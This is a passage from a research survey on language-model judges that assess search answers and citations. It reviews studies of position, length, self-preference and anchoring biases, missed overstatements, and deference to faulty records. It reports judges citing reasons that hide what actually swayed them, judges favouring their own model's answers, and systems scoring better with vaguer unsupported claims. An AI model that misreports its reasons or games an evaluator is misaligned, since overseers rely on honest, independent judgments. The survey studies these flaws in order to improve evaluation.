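Other evidence suggests that judges respond to credentials they can't check. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers, then had models judge each pair again with the labels swapped. On 100 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were reversed. It never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Judges also preferred answers labelled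 as the work of an expert. These are older models, but the result is a warning against trusting a judge's explanation of its choice. A judge swayed by an impressive list of references might well say it chose the answer for its thorough analysis.

Hou and colleagues suggest giving judges access to the cited documents. Austin Xu and colleagues built *ContextualJudgeBench* (2025) to test judges in a similar setting, where they see the context for the answers. The judge can then check claims against the evidence, so a wrong choice can't be blamed on missing sources.

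### A less careful crowd

People don't necessarily check sources either. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, opened a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous search systems and vote for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected about 12,650 votes. They then took roughly 800 conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis on SciArena with o4-mini, but merged the last two labels. The table shows $\gamma$ for each feature:

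| | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | (see above) |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. If the features are on the usual standardized scale, a coefficient $\gamma$ of 0.27 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%. When Miroyan and colleagues looked at examples, they found answers that cited loosely related pages or whose conclusions differed slightly from the source's.

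The two effects, +0.29 and +0.27, may be less similar than they appear. Gemini's labels contain mistakes, and each supporting citation that it wrongly labels irrelevant makes the two groups more alike. Longer answers also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both effects may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. Still, there is no sign that users penalized irrelevant citations, although the researchers apparently did.

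The obvious explanation is that the voters differed. SciArena's voters were researchers who had training and were reading about their own disciplines, where they may know the cited papers. Search Arena's users came from 136 countries and asked about whatever they liked, from laptops to market trends, and most people choosing a laptop won't read six web pages to check the answer.

The answers in the two studies also differed. In SciArena, software removed most of the formatting and both models worked from the same papers, so the number of citations was a poor measure of how thoroughly a system had searched. Search Arena's systems did their own searching, and those that searched more widely cited more pages, so users may have been rewarding better research rather than the citations themselves. Because both the voters and the answers differed, the two studies can't show how much of the difference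 in results is due to the voters.

Pairwise judges are usually tested by their agreement with human votes, but a judge that matched Search Arena's votes perfectly would reward irrelevant citations. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the votes as objectively correct. Three experts reviewed 100 of the pairs and agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

### Reports that only looked better

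*DeepResearch RewardBench* shows the errors judges make when comparing whole reports, using 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini applied detailed rubrics to produce the gold labels, and reviewers with doctoral-level training then checked the results. The reviewers initially agreed on the ranking only 63% of the time, so many of these choices are close.

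Seven large general-purpose models picked the right report from a pair 75% to 92% of the time. Reward models, which are trained to score answers and are often used to train other models, did worse, with none above 68%. GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it had also helped to score some of the reports for the labels, and it picked the best of three reports only 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then examined 52 wrong choices by three judges: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose cases that at least two of the judges had got wrong, and sorted the errors by the reasons the judges gave:

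| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The judge used criteria that weren't in the rubric | 63.5% |
| The judge lacked knowledge and called a true fact false | 7.7% |
| The judge overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% |
| The judge took structure or length for depth | 7.7% |
| The judge gave no reasons | 13.5% |

An example of the first kind is a question about improving small language models, either by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or by copying a larger model's behaviour. A third of the rubric's marks were for explaining why copying works better. The judges chose a report that barely covered this, because it had newer references and more concrete test results. Liu and colleagues count this as an error, but the judges compared the reports without the rubric, and someone who asked the question could reasonably have made the same choice. The 63.5%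 therefore largely measures how far a judge's own idea of a good report differs from the rubric writers'.

The other errors are easier to attribute to the judge, although each share of 7.7% is only four cases. In one case, two reports on China's highest-grossing films both gave the takings of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so this is about $2.1 billion, and the figure is real. Qwen3 misread *yi* as "billion", converted the total to $21.5 billion, and called it "clearly fabricated". It penalized the better report for this number but not the other report, which gave the same one. The film came out in January 2025, so it may not have been in the judge's training data, and people often use search engines to look up recent events.

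Gemini compared two reports on neural networks that keep learning, one with 40 real references and the other with none, and chose the one with none. It praised that report's specific details, such as a "60.82% power reduction" credited to a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, but noted that the citations might not be real. It seems to have treated precise figures as evidence in themselves.

In the case where DeepSeek mistook structure for depth, both reports were about a technical standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The better report was short and cited the official specification. DeepSeek chose the other, which was four times as long, for its diagrams, code samples, clear headings and performance figures, which came from a single blog. The pair's inclusion in the benchmark is odd, because Liu and colleagues meant to keep only reports whose lengths were within 10% of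 each other once links were removed.

Some of these weaknesses are specific to one model. When Liu and colleagues had a language model classify all the judges' errors, Qwen3 had made more than 80% of the knowledge errors and DeepSeek about 80% of the structure errors. A panel of different judges could outvote some of those errors, but it wouldn't help with the largest category, which all three judges shared.

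### Position

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it could all affect a model judge's verdict. In the earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review, swapping the order of the two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts.

In a 2026 audit, Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Twelve judges were within 5 points. Showing a judge the same pair in the same order again doesn't reveal this bias, because Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges on that test.

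A judge with no overall preference for the first or second position can still reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped, if it favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench's chatbot answers and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o mini reversed 38% on JudgeBench. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern on another dataset, where a very small model reversed 32% of its verdicts and much stronger models reversed 12% to 15%. On the research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, changing the order changed a judge's accuracy by up to 7 points.

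Judging each pair in both orders cancels a judge's general preference for the first or second position. If the judge picks a different answer when the order changes, the evaluator still doesn't know which is better, and this is most likely to happen when the two answers are close in quality.

### Length

In the same audit, length bias appears to have almost disappeared. For each judge, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict, and all 21 correlations were below 0.011. They caution that this result holds for one prompt and one way of measuring, and they don't claim the bias is gone.

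There are good reasons to doubt the figure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of the same models on pairs in which one answer had been padded out, and got very different results:

| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict in the audit | Preference for the longer answer in padded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
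| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The audit's correlations are suspiciously small, even though the two columns measure different things and needn't match. With 2,391 pairs judged in both orders, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.01, yet 17 of the 21 judges have correlations below 0.005. One possible cause is that the calculation recorded which position won in each order but didn't swap the lengths to match, so the effect of length in one order cancelled its effect in the other. *Judging the Judges* avoids this by identifying which answer was longer for each verdict.

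Llama 3.3 70B also favoured longer answers in Hou and colleagues' study, by 10 points per standard deviation. When told to ignore length, all four judges in the study made the same choice as before at least 97% of the time. Whether this preference counts as a bias depends on what readers want. On ResearchQA, the human raters favoured longer answers by 21 points, about twice as much as any of the judges did.

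### Self-preference

A judge that prefers its own model's answers may be biased, or those answers may be better. In the raw scores from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own output 1.09 points higher than other models' and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, but Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the study controlled for other factors.

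*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the opposite for medical answers. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer, so that a judge would not be counted as biased just for ranking its own good answer highly. Every judge still ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did.

Judges can show this bias without recognising their own work. If a model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe to combine, it will make that error in its answer and then approve the answer as judge. Hiding the models' names can't prevent this. In the medical study, hiding them made almost no difference, and judges were slightly less biased when they could see the names.

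*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate self-preference from poor judgement. The method measures how often a judge prefers its own model's wrong answers, then compares this with how often it prefers wrong answers from another model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Anyone using a judge to choose between search engines has reason to worry about both problems, because both benefit an engine built on the same model as the judge.

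## Why judges accept claims that go beyond the source

A judge that can read the cited page should be able to tell whether a claim goes further than the page does. Often it can't, even though the difference may be only a word or two. Suppose a page says, "The new method may improve flood forecasts in this river basin," and three search answers cite it:

| Claim in the answer | What changed |
|---|---|
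| In this river basin, the new method may improve flood forecasts. | Only the word order |
| The new method may improve flood forecasts in all river basins. | Scope: the claim covers more cases |
| The new method improves flood forecasts in this river basin. | Strength: the claim is more certain, because "may" is gone |

The page supports only the reordered claim. The other two use almost the same words and could well be true, so a judge that looks for matching words or plausibility would accept all three.

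### Steady verdicts, missed changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges with edits like these. They argue that a valid judge has to meet two conditions. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit keeps the meaning, and it must change when an edit makes the claim exceed the evidence. Each condition has its own measure:

$$S = \frac{\text{meaning-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged}}{\text{all meaning-preserving edits}}$$

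$$R = \frac{\text{meaning-changing edits that change the verdict}}{\text{all meaning-changing edits}}$$

A judge's score on one measure doesn't determine its score on the other. A judge that approves every claim without reading it has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit, even a change of formatting, has the opposite scores. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report S and R together.

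Most earlier research on judges tests only whether a verdict stays the same when it should, such as when an answer is padded or two answers swap positions. A judge could pass all of these tests and still not notice that an answer has dropped the source's "may". Chen and colleagues also predict that having several judges vote would make verdicts steadier but not more sensitive, though they haven't tested this.

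For the main test, a language model made twelve kinds of edit to sentences from scientific texts. Four widened the scope of the claim, three made it stronger, and five were meant to change only the surface wording. A model from another family checked that the facts hadn't changed. Three human annotators then judged which edits made a sentence claim more than its evidence allowed, labelling 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original. If models had done the labelling, the experiment would only have measured whether one model agreed with another. Any two annotators agreed on about 85% of the pairs, and the majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to change the meaning.

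The surface edits caused more trouble. To lengthen sentences, the model at first added phrases such as "as is well known", which the annotators pointed out make a claim that isn't in the evidence. Even after Chen and colleagues removed these phrases, the annotators couldn't agree on whether lengthening a sentence with a more precise description changes its claim. Chen and colleagues therefore left both kinds of lengthening out of the final test and kept only changes of formatting, register and word order.

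Seven judges from seven companies, none of them the editing or checking model, graded the sentences on a numerical scale. Chen and colleagues converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen to keep S at or above 0.90. This stopped a judge from getting a high R simply by changing its verdict too readily.

| Edit | Type | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
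| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Turning one observation into a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Dropping the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | Meaning kept | 8.4% |
| Making the register more formal | Meaning kept | 5.3% |
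| Changing the formatting | Meaning kept | 2.9% |

The judges rarely changed their verdict when they shouldn't have (average S was 0.945), but they also kept it after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it (average R was 0.319). R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The judges caught 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges missed more strength edits than scope edits, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Chen and colleagues predicted this before running the test. They reasoned that a widened claim usually contains a word such as "all" that signals the change, while a claim that has lost its hedge reads as a normal, confident sentence. A judge can notice the missing hedge only by comparing the claim with the source.

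The line between the two types is debatable. The study counts dropping the conditions under which something was observed as a change of strength, but this also makes the claim cover more situations. Moving it to the scope group would change the averages to 38% for scope and 22% for strength, and widen the gap to 0.16. The changes judges miss most would then be changes in how certain the claim sounds.

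The model that checked the edits had the same weakness. It flagged only 24% of scope edits and 9% of strength edits as claiming more than the original sentence. In an early version of the project, it rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed its other checks, each time with the explanation that the wording had changed but the change didn't matter. This suggests that judges sometimes detect the missing hedge but treat it as unimportant, in which case a clearer instruction might help more than a model that is better at detecting changes.

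These results come mostly from small, inexpensive models, so they don't show how a leading model would do. Part of the insensitivity may also come from the grading scale. GLM 4.7 Flash rarely used most of the available grades, which left only two usable cut-offs, and a judge like that can detect an overstatement without changing its grade. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent, giving the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. The study covers four domains but doesn't report results for each. It also omits the prompt the judges received, and the wording of the prompt can have a large effect.

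The abstract also states that pressure to be accurate moves scope and strength in opposite directions, so a model told to be accurate would make narrower claims but state them more firmly. This is still a hypothesis, because the body of the paper lists the experiment as not yet done. If true, it would explain an odd earlier finding that such instructions made models overgeneralize more.

### Test sets that can be solved without reading

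Chen and colleagues think many of the usual tests can't show how many overstatements judges miss, because a program that understands nothing can guess a good share of the right answers.

Researchers trained simple classifiers on public collections of answer pairs with the better answer marked. The classifiers had no access to any evidence and used only features such as the length of each answer, the number of digits and punctuation marks, or short strings of characters.

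| Test set | Correct choices from surface form alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the range of 55% to 67% is only 5 to 17 points above chance. In RM-Bench, style reveals very little about which answer is better, because every answer is written in three styles and the answers are compared in all combinations of style. The abstract gives the range for five collections, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers rather than pairs. The character strings can be up to five letters long, so the classifiers could also use some whole words, not just form.

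Norman and colleagues found that judges agree with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs. A classifier that understands neither answer reaches 67.4% on MT-Bench, about halfway between guessing and the judges' result. A judge's agreement with the labels on such a test is therefore weak evidence that it has read the answers carefully.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a cue such as length. It was designed to keep judges from scoring well by picking the longer answer, but it overcorrected, and picking the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time.

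None of these collections tests whether a page supports a claim, but tests of support could easily have the same flaw. If one model writes faithful claims and another exaggerates them, the exaggerated claims may be longer or repeat a few phrases. A judge could learn to detect these differences without using the source. In one of the group's own collections, where an answer's label depended on how a model had generated it, the classifiers picked the right answer 99.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing such a classifier's score next to the judge's score.

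### When a related source passes for support

Leading models also have trouble with overstated claims. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, studied claims whose cited source is real and on the right topic but too weak for the wording. Their examples come from medicine and history:

- A source says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer says that they were.
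- A source puts the number of people whom one Ebola patient typically infects at 1.5 to 2.0, and the answer says 2.0.
- A source reports a trial in children with prolonged epileptic seizures, and the answer applies the result to patients of all ages.

The group calls this "citation laundering", because the citation makes an overstated claim look credible. *LegalCiteTrust* draws a similar distinction for legal reports. One label records whether the report describes a legal source faithfully, and another records whether the source supports the specific claim it is cited for, rather than a narrower claim or just the same topic. For example, a report can summarize a court ruling accurately but cite it for a rule the court never set.

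Wang and colleagues built 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but the passage justifies only one of them, and the other goes slightly beyond it. Two research assistants reviewed every pair and had to ignore whether the claims were true. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash, scored one claim at a time. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the justified claim a higher score than the overstated one.

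| What the prompt asked | Pairs on which the judge failed |
|---|---|
| Does the passage support the claim? | 47.2% |
| Does the passage justify wording this strong? | 24.5% |
| The same, with a list of the kinds of overstatement | 24.5% |
| A prompt with a list of irrelevant criteria | 50.9% |

Asking judges about the strength of a claim's wording cut the failures in half. Listing the kinds of overstatement didn't reduce them further, so prompt writers don't have to anticipate every way a claim can go too far. The result also casts doubt on scores from the many evaluations that ask only whether a page "supports" a claim, because a judge can reasonably answer yes when the page supports just the gist.

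The 47.2% isn't a false pass rate, however, because Wang and colleagues count ties as failures. A judge whose labels convert to only three scores (1, 0.5 and 0) will often give two similar claims the same score. It may have accepted both claims or rejected both, and rejecting both means it was too strict. With the prompt about strength, the published averages imply that a judge ranked the overstated claim higher in only about one of the 194 failures. Apart from any unusable replies, nearly all the others were ties. Ties also explain why a program that counts shared words failed on only 32.8% of pairs, fewer than the judges with the ordinary prompt. Its scores have many decimal places, so they are rarely equal.

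The judges were best at noticing when a claim turned a correlation into a cause. They were worse at noticing changes to hedges, numbers and dates, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding about missing hedges. The test passages were chosen to have a clear limit that a claim could overstep, so the failure rates don't measure how often real search answers overstate their sources.

GPT-4o made a cruder version of this mistake at TREC, where it rated sentences as partially supported when they only shared a theme with the passage. The subtler version is probably harder to catch in an audit, because the source is real, covers the right subject and uses most of the same words as the claim. The auditor has to read it closely to find the problem.

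### Listing the counterevidence and ruling against it

Judges sometimes give a verdict despite clearly detecting the evidence against it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence that people gathered from the web. A claim can be supported, refuted, short of evidence, or "conflicting", meaning the evidence points both ways or the claim is true only because it leaves something out.

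One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu gave four newer judges 150 claims labelled "conflicting", and the judges marked 21% to 48% of them as either supported or refuted, even though the prompt explained the "conflicting" label at length, gave three examples and told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted". The rate rose to between 59% and 64% when the prompt only named and briefly defined the four labels.

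To find out whether the judges had overlooked the other side, Xu had them list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. They then received the claim, the evidence and their own list. The table shows the conflicting claims on which they still gave a one-sided verdict:

| Judge | One-sided verdicts | Of these, counterevidence was on the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
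| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

In about two thirds of their one-sided verdicts, the two strongest judges had written down the evidence on the other side and then ruled against it. Xu got nearly the same result in a separate test, which asked the judges in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways and made them quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had originally given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. For claims they had correctly judged one-sided, the rates were only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively.

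A judge has to weigh evidence, so ruling against some of it isn't always a mistake. Someone could reasonably decide that the claim about face masks is refuted rather than conflicting. Whether such a ruling is an error depends on whether the "conflicting" label is right, and Xu acknowledges that nobody has confirmed these labels. When two reviewers tried the task on 20 claims, they gave the same label to only half. One labeled three claims "conflicting" and the other labeled two, with no overlap. The study also counts wrong "supported" and "refuted" verdicts together, although only wrong "supported" verdicts involve accepting a claim that goes beyond its evidence.

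Making the list first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges, but for GPT-5.6 Terra new errors offset much of the gain. Its rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, while the share of one-sided claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. It avoided 17 errors and made 11 new ones, so the main change was that it called more claims conflicting.

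The judge's confidence doesn't help much in spotting wrong verdicts either. In the earlier panel of three models, average confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it took the right side. Voting sometimes made the verdict worse. In 13 of the panel's 27 wrong verdicts, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

The judges in this study always received evidence that people had selected, so bad retrieval can't explain the errors. The exact error rates are less certain, because 22% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts changed when Xu ran it through a different hosting company with the same prompt and claims.

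### Trusting a record over the documents

Evaluators often give the judge extra information to help it check a claim against its source, such as a database entry, the result of an automatic check or a score from an earlier round. Because a short, official-looking line is easier to use than a long document, the judge may rely on it instead of reading the source.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. New RFCs regularly replace old ones, so an answer can mislead by accurately reporting an RFC that is no longer in force. The official index lists every replacement, which gave the group reliable gold labels without annotators.

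They took 48 cases in which a new RFC had replaced an old one, and for each wrote an answer that cited the old RFC at a date when the new one already applied. They gave the judge the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but removed any sentence in the summaries that stated the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In some runs the judge also received the cited RFC's status from a record of replacements. They then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed the old RFC as "in force" for 24 answers. A judge got credit only if it reported that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

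The results for those 24 answers were:

| What the judge saw besides the documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| The record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The record, called an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| The record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

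Gemini caught 23 of the 24 errors when it had only the documents, but just one when it also had the faulty record. It passed the other 23 answers without comment. Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped only a little. When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, or told that it was an unverified note from an automatic tagger, three of them caught roughly as many errors as they had without it. Gemma still missed most of the errors it had caught without the record.

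The judges' error is understandable, because the prompt presented the line as the result of a record lookup and didn't indicate that the record had gaps. People routinely rely on official registers too. With an intact record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. But a simple program that looks up the RFC in the record would have caught all 48, so the judges added almost nothing to the record on this task.

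The reply format also helps explain why Gemini didn't report conflicts between the record and the documents. When Shah and colleagues gave the judges an option to report them, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 answers. The other judges rarely or never used it, so the format doesn't explain why they didn't report conflicts.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete also brought back errors that the record had prevented. The group had written 48 correct answers citing an RFC that a newer one had amended but not replaced. From the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these RFCs replaced, and Gemini 6. With the record, neither made that mistake. With the warning added, the errors returned to exactly 8 and 6, although the record was right about every one of these RFCs. After the warning, the judges seem to have stopped using the record altogether instead of comparing it with the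 documents case by case, as a careful person would.

Even without the record, the judges may have relied more on resemblance than on close reading. Every amended RFC that they wrongly called replaced had nearly the same title as the newer document. Gemma caught 29 of 33 real replacements when the titles were nearly the same, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. Similar titles are a good clue among RFCs but would be a poor one among contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes.

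The comparisons rest on few items. A second random selection of deleted entries again lowered every judge's catches (Gemini's fell from 22 to 4), but half of the 24 items in that selection were also in the first. In a pilot with a different selection, Claude lost only one of its 11 catches, so its results in particular depend on which entries are missing. Claude's recovery after the warnings was also not statistically significant once the group corrected for the number of tests. The judges read summaries rather than whole documents. The group first tried the test on Indian regulations for rooftop solar power, but the answer key failed its quality checks, so those results can't show whether the pattern holds for laws.

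The judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment did the reverse, overruling a wrong reference answer they were instructed to follow. One difference is that those judges could already answer the questions, especially those about famous people. Few models will reliably recall which obscure technical standard replaced which. A judge may be most likely to defer to a supplied signal when it can't answer confidently from memory, which is also when the evaluator most needs it to read the source. No experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

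### Earlier scores

Many systems revise an answer if a judge scores it too low, then have the judge score it again. If the new prompt includes the old score, the second score may not be independent of the first.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using 20 texts of decent quality: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. Eight judges scored each text many times on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave a score from an earlier attempt. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, and the text was the same in every run, so an independent judge would have ignored the earlier score.

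Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Model size did not predict how much the scores fell. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lowered its scores by only 0.03 points, while the 3-billion version lowered them by 0.25 and the 8-billion version hardly changed them.

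This effect may differ slightly from anchoring in psychology, where a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. When the group examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible score, showing it a failing score made a large difference, but whether that score was very low or nearly a pass mattered much less. The judge seems to have reacted mainly to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. The prompts with a score also gave the attempt number, so the score itself may not account for the whole effect.

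This experiment used only low earlier scores, so it shows judges becoming too strict. For unsupported claims, it matters more whether a high earlier score makes judges too lenient, and the evidence on that is indirect. In a second experiment, on human-labeled classification data from industry, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave the judge a wrong earlier label, which blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to incorrect ones. A judge that sees "supported" next to a claim from the last round might well accept it for the same reason. However, neither experiment involved citations, and the judges in the main experiment were models from 2025 or earlier.

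People do something similar. TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels agreed with them more often than assessors who didn't. This can be reasonable, since an earlier reviewer's opinion is normally worth something. But an evaluator who asks for a second judgment usually wants an independent one, and will count agreement between the two as confirmation.

Neither telling the judge to disregard the earlier score nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect on scores, although the latter instruction improved accuracy somewhat on the industry data. Shah and colleagues explain that their own warning worked better because it named a specific, true defect in the record, and the judge had documents that contradicted the record. A general instruction to ignore a number gives the judge no such reason to doubt it. A simpler solution for earlier scores is to leave them out of the prompt. An incomplete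 record of replacements is harder to leave out, because it also prevented false alarms about documents still in force.

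## What happens when systems are built or trained against the judge

A judge's ranking becomes unreliable when its error rates differ between systems. Suppose that 80% of system A's claims and 70% of system B's are supported, and that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of each system's supported claims. B's unsupported claims are vaguer, so the judge accepts 60% of them but only 20% of A's unsupported claims. Overall, the judge accepts 84.5% of B's claims and 80% of A's, so it ranks B higher even though more of A's claims are supported.

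| Share of all claims | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, and the judge accepts them | 76% | 66.5% |
| Unsupported, but the judge accepts them | 4% | 18% |
| **Score from the judge** | **80%** | **84.5%** |
| **Real support** | **80%** | **70%** |

A's score is exactly right because the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. B's score is 14.5 points too high, which ranks the worse system first. Correcting the scores statistically would restore the correct order only if the evaluator had measured the judge's error rates on A and B separately.

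In a one-off audit, this error produces one wrong comparison. It does more damage when a developer tries many versions of a system and keeps whichever scores best. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. A version with 70% of its claims supported would score 72.5%. Raising support to 80% would raise the score to 80%. Leaving support at 70% but making the unsupported claims vague enough that the judge accepts 60% of them would raise the score to 84.5%. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version would therefore choose the vaguer one, even without intending to.

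This kind of difference between systems can arise when a judge favors answers from its own model. It can also arise when a system uses the judge's own method to write or filter its answers. Researchers call this second case circularity.

### The case for replacing assessors

The main dispute about circularity comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. It concerns relevance (whether a passage helps answer a query), but much of the argument also applies to whether a passage supports a claim.

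UMBRELA, the judge at the centre of the dispute, is an open-source copy of a tool Microsoft developed for Bing. It uses GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing at least part of an answer). *UMBRELA* (2024) reported that rankings of older TREC submissions based on these grades were similar to rankings based on human labels.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA on new material from the TREC 2024 RAG Track. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of search results, and NIST assessors judged the passages for 27 queries in the traditional way. The submissions were ranked by a score that covers the first 20 results and gives more weight to those near the top. The rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels had a tau of 0.89.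 The queries came from recent Bing logs, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training.

As with support labels, agreement was much weaker at a finer level. Within a single query, tau averaged only 0.55. The assessors were also stricter than UMBRELA. Of the passages UMBRELA gave the top grade, they kept 263 there and lowered 384 by one grade.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace human assessors when ranking systems. They also tried having people edit its labels or judge only the passages it hadn't rejected, and neither brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one. They acknowledge that no two assessors judged the same queries independently. Without that comparison, it's hard to know whether 0.89 is as good as a second group of people would manage.

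### The case against

Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of the paper's co-authors, had argued the opposite two months earlier in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024). He starts from the idea that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were the best judge of relevance, he reasons, one would use it as the search engine.

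Soboroff argues that an answer key limits what an evaluation can measure. A system that copies the key gets a perfect score, while one that finds a relevant document missing from the key loses marks. If an old model wrote the key, a better model will look worse than the old one. Keys written by people also have this limit, but he considers human performance the right ideal because search engines exist to serve people.

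An experiment published in 2001 scored real search systems against randomly chosen results that had been marked as relevant. The best systems ranked among the worst because they had found documents that the others missed. The scores measured how much each system resembled the rest.

Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model can write the answer key if it has information the systems lack, such as human labels for the same queries. It could also look for assessors' mistakes or produce rough training data.

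The ceiling matters less for support than for relevance, because a support judge checks the claims a system makes rather than supplying an ideal answer to match. If the judge's error rates are the same for every system and add up to less than 100%, more supported claims mean a higher score on average, even for a system that reads sources better than the judge does. Error rates that differ between systems are the more serious problem for support.

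Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, show how that difference can arise. They reanalysed the TREC data and found that weak systems had raised the overall tau. Among the 20 best systems it was 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of the pairs. This level of agreement is a poor basis for claiming that a new system beats the best existing one.

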